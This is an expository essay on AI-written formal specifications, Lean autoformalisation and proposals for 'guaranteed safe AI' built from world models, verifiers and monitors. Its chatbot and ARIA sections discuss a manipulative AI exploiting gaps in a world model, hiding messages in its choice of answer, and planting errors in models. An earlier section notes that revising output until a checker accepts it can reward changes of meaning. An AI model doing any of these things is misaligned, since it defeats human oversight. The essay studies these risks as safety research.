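A language model often writes a specification for code that already exists, and the code may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Language models wrote a specification in ACSL for each program from its code and task description, without being told whether the program was correct. A verifier then checked the program against the specification.

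If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Take the task of returning the larger of two numbers x and y, and a faulty program that returns the smaller one as its result r. A model could write three kinds of specification:

| Specification | Verdict on the faulty program | Why |
|---|---|---|
| r ≥ x and r ≥ y, and r = x or r = y | Fails | It is faithful and exposes the bug. |
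| r = x or r = y | Passes | It is too weak, since the smaller number also qualifies. |
| r ≤ x and r ≤ y | Passes | It describes what the code does instead of the task. |

Wang and colleagues call specifications like the one in the middle row "weak" and those like the one in the bottom row "misled". They found both kinds among the specifications that let faulty programs pass. To tell them apart, they ran up to 40 test cases and recorded whether the specification accepted runs that gave wrong answers and whether it rejected runs that gave right ones.

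Prompting the model to work out the conditions from the task description alone, before looking at the code, did not fully remove the problem. Including the task description didn't raise the share of correct programs that passed verification, so a developer who watched only the pass rate might think the description made no difference. HoarePrompt, an informal method in which a language model reasons about the program in English, was better at predicting whether a program did its task.

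This result should worry anyone who plans to have one AI system write code, a specification and a proof. A successful proof might show only that the specification repeats the code's mistake. Writing the specification from the request alone, before the code exists, prevents mistakes from being copied from the code.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells autoformalisation to companies that want to check a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Its Automated Reasoning checks became generally available in August 2025. Language models first turn the policy into variables and logical rules, which the company can inspect and edit. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

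Suppose a firm gives parental leave to full-time staff who have worked there for more than a year. The rule might be

$$\mathrm{fullTime} \wedge \mathrm{months} > 12 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{leave}$$

If an employee says they joined two years ago and the chatbot replies that they qualify, the solver will find that the reply doesn't follow, because the employee may be part-time.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". In a 2025 paper, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon were more specific, reporting over 99% soundness for the underlying method on their benchmarks. This means it almost never declared an invalid statement valid. The figure doesn't count valid answers that the system declined to approve, so it is useful to a bank that would rather withhold a correct answer than give a wrong one. Part of the method is to translate each statement several times and compare the results,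 since disagreement reveals a doubtful translation.

The company is still responsible for the rules themselves. If the example had "months ≥ 12", the solver would approve leave for someone who had worked there for exactly a year, and that approval would follow logically from the rule as written.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no AI system can be a fully reliable translator. They distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. One is to use a written proof as a guide to find a Lean proof of a theorem that somebody has already translated correctly. The other is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments.

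A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof it was based on is correct. Researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write the proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, so the Lean proof was valid even though the original was wrong.

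Bastounis and colleagues' main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate, about pressure, has a different form and a different proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They argue that Lean hasn't checked the paper's proof, so mathematicians still have to check it.

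This dispute matters less for software, because a user who wants a program not to crash doesn't care which proof establishes that it won't. Only the statement has to be faithful, and the paper's theoretical argument is about statements.

It starts with an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

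$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This looks trivial, and it is, provided that r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then there is no such smallest number, and the remark is about nothing. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator must translate the remark if r exists and refuse if it doesn't.

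No algorithm can decide between these cases for every polynomial. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always do this. The textbook problem is harder than the halting problem. A machine that could solve the halting problem could tell whether the equation has a solution for one particular n by checking whether a search for a solution would ever finish. But it would have to repeat this for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if every n had a solution, it would never reach the end. More elaborate definitions are harder still, without limit, which is why the paper calls faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

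Lean won't detect the mistake. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one, and r doesn't exist. An AI system might translate "the smallest natural number such that" with a standard Lean function that returns 0 when there is no such number. Then n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

The argument relies on a broad idea of ambiguity. The textbook's remark has only one reading, but it tacitly assumes that r exists, which is uncertain. The paper requires the translator to find out by itself whether this assumption is true. A translator could instead state the assumption explicitly, as in "if there is such an n, then…", or ask the author. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author stated no such condition, so adding one changes the claim. But a reader who sees the condition in the Lean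 text at least knows what the author still has to prove.

The result also concerns a translator that is right about every possible text, a standard people can't meet either. Verification has the same kind of limit, since no program can decide for every other program whether it finishes. Dafny can still prove that particular programs finish because it doesn't have to succeed on every program. The theorem likewise doesn't rule out a translator that is useful and never wrong but sometimes answers "I can't tell whether this is well defined."

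A common way of building translators is to have an AI system revise its output until Lean accepts it. This is risky because it rewards any change that gets the text accepted, including a change of meaning. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, and had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon disputed the translations' accuracy. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and couldn't find any that were accurate.

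### Buzzard's tests for "checked in Lean"

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who started the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, has a post on the Xena blog listing questions to ask when an AI company announces that Lean has checked its proof. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. An expert can often tell by reading a few lines, but some statements depend on a long chain of definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematical library.

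The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October 2026, is a similar case. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. This kind of evidence works for a famous theorem that mathematicians already believe, but it's much weaker for a new specification of a program, where a mistake may just as easily make the statement trivial.

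Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper doesn't state the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, this problem affects around 38 of the 290. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed it was more than that.

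Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. When he tried this with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. A reviewer also has to look for gaps, because a file can compile without a real proof of the theorem. Lean lets an author use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add new axioms.

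Only the question about the statement needs human judgement. A computer can compile the code and list any gaps or extra axioms.

### What learned translators have solved

In nearly forty years, Cyc never automated the translation of English into logic. Language models can now translate sentences that no grammar of the 1980s could have parsed. They usually interpret "with a code" in "a card with a code" as describing the card, so users don't have to write in a controlled language such as Attempto Controlled English (ACE).

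ACE's misreadings follow fixed rules that a user can learn, whereas a language model produces a plausible formula for almost any sentence and makes mistakes that follow no learnable rule. The model's common sense can even cause mistakes, because the knowledge that lets it guess what a careless author meant also lets it repair a wrong proof when it should have reported the error.

The hardest decisions come before translation. Tolmach and Klaus write that for a queue shared by several programs, a person must settle, among other things, whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations nothing may interrupt. The request "make the queue safe" specifies none of these. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the same point about TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once: "to verify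 a property, we need to have a property to verify!"

AI systems can help people choose between possible specifications by finding cases where the specifications give different results. A shop owner may not be able to read a formula about sorting, but can easily say which of two orders at the same price should come first. This approach suits requests whose consequences a person can judge from examples. It works less well for "never mislead the user", because two people might often disagree about which replies are misleading, and the formula would have to follow one person's judgment. The British research agency ARIA is funding tools for auditing specifications.

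## Formal models of the world as a basis for safety guarantees

A specification about harm has to refer to events outside the computer, whereas one for a sorting program only has to cover the program's input and output. To verify that a system avoids harm, a verifier therefore also needs a formal description of how the system's actions lead to those events. This description is the world model, and any proof that relies on it only establishes what happens in the model, which may differ from what happens in the world.

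### The gap between a model and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the report didn't believe it, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected from it, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because the software could have met its specification perfectly and still reported the moon as missiles.

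Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that every model must leave things out, because nobody could reason about the world in full detail. For example, some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal, so they often miss bicycles. But a computer that changes a traffic light or launches a missile acts on the real world, including the parts its model omits. Although logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, Smith pointed out that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

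The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argues in *Program verification* that deduction can verify an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not a program running on a machine, which is a physical cause. He concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Verification researchers were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accuses Fetzer of wrongly assuming that they wanted an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agrees that a model is different from the thing it models, and calls confusing the two the "Fallacy of Identification". But he points out that all applied mathematics has this gap, and that models of computers are better than most because people build computers and know how they work.

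Engineers routinely depend on such models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of bridges later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The theory did not describe bridges perfectly, but it was accurate enough. Whether anything similar is possible for AI depends on which part of the world the model has to describe.

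### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that share three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification according to the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

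Suppose an AI system decides how much water to release from a reservoir, which holds up to 100 units and now contains 80. The world model has one equation and one assumption:

$$\text{level tomorrow} = \text{level today} + \text{rain} - \text{release}, \qquad 0 \le \text{rain} \le 10$$

The specification is that the level must not exceed 100 in the next five days. If the AI system proposes releasing 6 units a day, the level can rise by at most 4 a day and reaches 100 on the fifth day in the worst case, so the verifier accepts the plan. It would reject a plan to release 5 units a day, because the level could then reach 105.

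The verifier checks only the plan, so the same proof works whether the plan came from a neural network with a trillion weights or was chosen at random. Nobody has to bound attention heads or explain how the network reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a world model to be simpler than a system that acts well in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a method for playing chess well. They trace the three-part design to the General Problem Solver, a symbolic program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

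The reservoir model allows a range of rainfall rather than predicting the amount, and the verifier has to check every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by specifying a set of things they might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. This avoids the need to predict human behaviour accurately, but the set has to include whatever people actually do.

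A guarantee can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If a world model has an independent probability ε of being wrong at each step, the probability that it stays correct for n steps is (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so long-term guarantees need extremely reliable models. The proof can't provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

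The proposals therefore include a monitor that compares the model with what happens. If 15 units of rain fell in a day, the monitor would detect that the assumption had failed and switch to a backup, such as opening the floodgates. In one design, the AI system stays in control only while the backup could still restore safety, which requires some margin. On the fifth day of the plan above, the reservoir may be full, and it could be too late to open the floodgates.

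Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made the stronger claim in 2023 that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, sensors, memory and processors would also come with proofs based on physics, including a guarantee that any tampering would be revealed. Verifiable conventional software would replace neural networks in deployed systems or in their key parts.

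The two proposals are easy to confuse because Tegmark and Omohundro helped write both. The 2024 paper accepts much weaker guarantees than the 2023 plan, including estimates that only become reliable with more computation, and recommends combining them with testing and other methods. Showing that nobody can derive a machine's safety from the laws of physics would undermine the 2023 plan but not the proof about the reservoir.

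### Neural controllers and Lyapunov functions

World models work best for machines whose behaviour follows known equations. A neural controller is a network that reads a machine's sensors and issues commands, often many times a second. Engineers usually verify the controller in advance, together with the machine's equations. This requires reasoning about the network's weights, which is feasible because these networks are small.

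Let x be a machine's deviation from its target position, and u the controller's command. Suppose the machine follows the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u$$

With no command, any deviation grows, as when a broom balanced on its end starts to fall. The command u = −2x would fix this, because dx/dt would then be −x and the deviation would shrink. A trained network will only approximate −2x, so suppose a verifier has proved that its output is always within 0.1 of this value when x is between −1 and 1. Now let V = x². Then

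$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x\,\frac{dx}{dt} \;\le\; -2x^2 + 0.2\,|x|$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever the deviation is greater than 0.1. A machine that starts between −1 and 1 therefore never leaves that range, and its deviation keeps shrinking towards 0.1 or less.

V is a Lyapunov function. It works like the height of a ball in a bowl, since a ball that always rolls downhill ends up near the bottom whatever path it takes. The proof therefore covers all future time without requiring any paths to be calculated.

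In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate, something hard to find but much easier to check. When a system is too complicated for anyone to write down a suitable function, a neural network can learn one. A verifier then has to check that the function decreases wherever it should.

Other tools work forward in time. They compute the system's reachable set, which contains every state it could be in at each moment, and check that this set contains no unsafe states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four such tools attempted 12 benchmarks, each with a neural controller and a set of equations. The table lists five of the benchmarks.

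| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Reaches a given height and stays there | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes, but JuliaReach could not |
| Aeroplane | Stays within limits on position and angle for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
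| Pole balanced on a cart | Is upright and still after 8 seconds | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller range of starting states |
| Docking spacecraft | Obeys a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool proved it |

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and verifiers can handle some far larger networks when checking the network alone. The feedback between controller and machine makes the problem harder because each step starts from an overestimate of where the machine might be, and the overestimates can build up. In the docking benchmark, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew until it was useless. JuliaReach could prove the property if the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same proofs and violations as in 2025.

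In one benchmark, a collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations. The tools used two simplified models of the pilot, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe with the first model and found a violation with the second. The network and the property were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the model of the pilot.

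### Objections and replies

The main critics are Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has replied to both.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even small language models have far too many weights to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees aren't about the weights. Hatfield-Dodds anticipates this and argues that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody now has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a hydrologist can dispute the figure of 10 units of rain a day, but an explicit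 model still contains only the assumptions that somebody thought to include.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical events. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission. Ammann replies that a model can be wrong as long as it errs on the safe side, and that a monitor can catch its failures. A sceptic in the comments objects that a monitor would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", and one researcher in the field concedes that the name is misleading, but a monitor is still worth keeping for the cases the proof doesn't cover.

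Dickson also considers the most serious threats too complex to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need data on the body's initial state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann thinks these comparisons demand too much precision, because it is possible to bound the level of a reservoir without tracking individual raindrops. Her reply is convincing for systems in which small unknowns have small effects. She limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains.

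Dickson and Ammann disagree about how much AI will help with modelling. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected that only superintelligence, if anything, would help much with modelling. Ammann expected AI assistants for modelling to arrive soon. The proofs that AI systems now write don't settle this, because both expected progress on proofs.

A buyer also needs a way to check that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. Dickson thinks this would take continual physical inspection. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and special hardware, but grants that people would then have to trust the hardware.

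Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restricting AI systems to tools would keep them safe, since a short program can repeatedly ask a tool what to do next and then do it. Omohundro agrees that tools are easy to turn into agents. He concludes that the equipment an agent might misuse should be protected by a gatekeeper that rejects any command without a valid proof.

### A DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA to order, and someone could use one to produce a dangerous virus. How hard it is to prove the machine safe depends on the specification.

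If the machine must never make anything harmful to humans, the verifier needs a model of how any DNA sequence could affect a human body. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The 2024 paper suggests machines that cannot make certain pathogens, but it also includes a more ambitious example, in which an AI system verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. A commenter accuses Dickson of attacking the broader demand when the paper suggested only the pathogen example, but Dickson's objection is strong against the more ambitious one.

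Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had a simpler rule in mind. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would refuse to make any others. A check that compares a sequence with a list is as easy to verify as the password filter, and the proof involves no biology. The board makes the biological judgements and can get them wrong, and scientists would have to wait for its approval before making anything new. Someone could also open the machine and bypass the check, so the plan still needs secure hardware.

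Ammann's version is somewhere in between. A virus has to enter a cell to infect a person, so a program would compare every protein the virus could make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus would be safe. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable because it errs on the side of safety.

She admits that the wider screening system she builds on this idea is too hard for current technology. The check is sound only if the list of surface proteins and the model of how they interact are complete enough. Hatfield-Dodds points out that much of human molecular biology is still unknown, which makes that less likely. The check would also miss toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone.

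### A chatbot that must not manipulate people

A world model for a chatbot would have to describe how a reply affects the person who reads it. The rule "never mislead the user" raises the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking that rule requires finding out what a neural network believes.

A world model that allowed every possible user reaction would make the verifier reject nearly every reply. With a narrower model, a manipulative system could look for people whose reactions the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

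Ammann doesn't claim that the method can produce a safe chatbot, because natural language is too open-ended. She would stop an AI system capable of manipulation from talking to people freely. Instead, it would receive a formal problem and return a solution that a verifier can check. The system might still hide a message in its choice between several valid solutions, so she would require a proof that there is only one valid solution. For the reservoir, the problem could be to find the smallest whole number of units that is safe to release every day. The only correct answer is 6, so the system can either give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information.

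This would make manipulation very difficult, but the resulting system would no longer be a chatbot. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work people could put in this form. The share may be large for engineering and logistics, but most of what people now use language models for would not fit.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

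The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead extend its modelling and proof tools, which it had designed for controlling physical systems, to software and hardware.

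Ammann had taken over as director by May 2026, when a new programme thesis described the resulting changes. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to the open-source tools. According to the thesis, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The programme's first application is cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The plan is to move on to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

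ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for an agreement, and it has not given up on modelling the physical world. Still, the programme has moved towards the area where, for the reason Barwise gave, models are most reliable. The critics mostly accept this area too. One commenter on Ammann's reply had said that better software security would be welcome but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Ammann sees it as part of one, because secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system or its users could do.

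### Is this Cyc's task again?

A world model for open-ended settings would need a great deal of everyday knowledge stated formally, the kind that Cyc's staff spent decades writing by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems write most of it. Language models could write parts of the world model as programs that include probabilities. Another option is to learn many competing theories from data and weight them by how well they fit, so that disagreement between them shows where the model is uncertain.

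A world model can also be narrower in scope than Cyc, which was meant to support reasoning about anything. It only has to cover what matters for its specification, so the reservoir model can leave out facts about horses and barns. This advantage shrinks as the setting becomes more open. A model for a general assistant would have to include everything the assistant's advice might change, which brings back the frame problem.

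Dalrymple and colleagues also argue for optimism on the grounds that the most worrying AI systems, those that could reliably carry out complicated plans in the real world, could exist only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. But such a system might store its knowledge in its weights, where nobody can audit it, as language models do with common sense. It would also need to find only one harmful plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out all of them.

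Ammann doesn't want AI systems to build world models entirely by themselves, because they could introduce errors, perhaps deliberately. She wants human experts to be able to check the result. Machines have removed much of the work of writing the models but not of reviewing them, and reviewers usually find it easier to spot a wrong rule than a missing one. A reviewer of the warning system at Thule could have found every rule correct and still not noticed that the rules failed to account for radar echoes from the moon.
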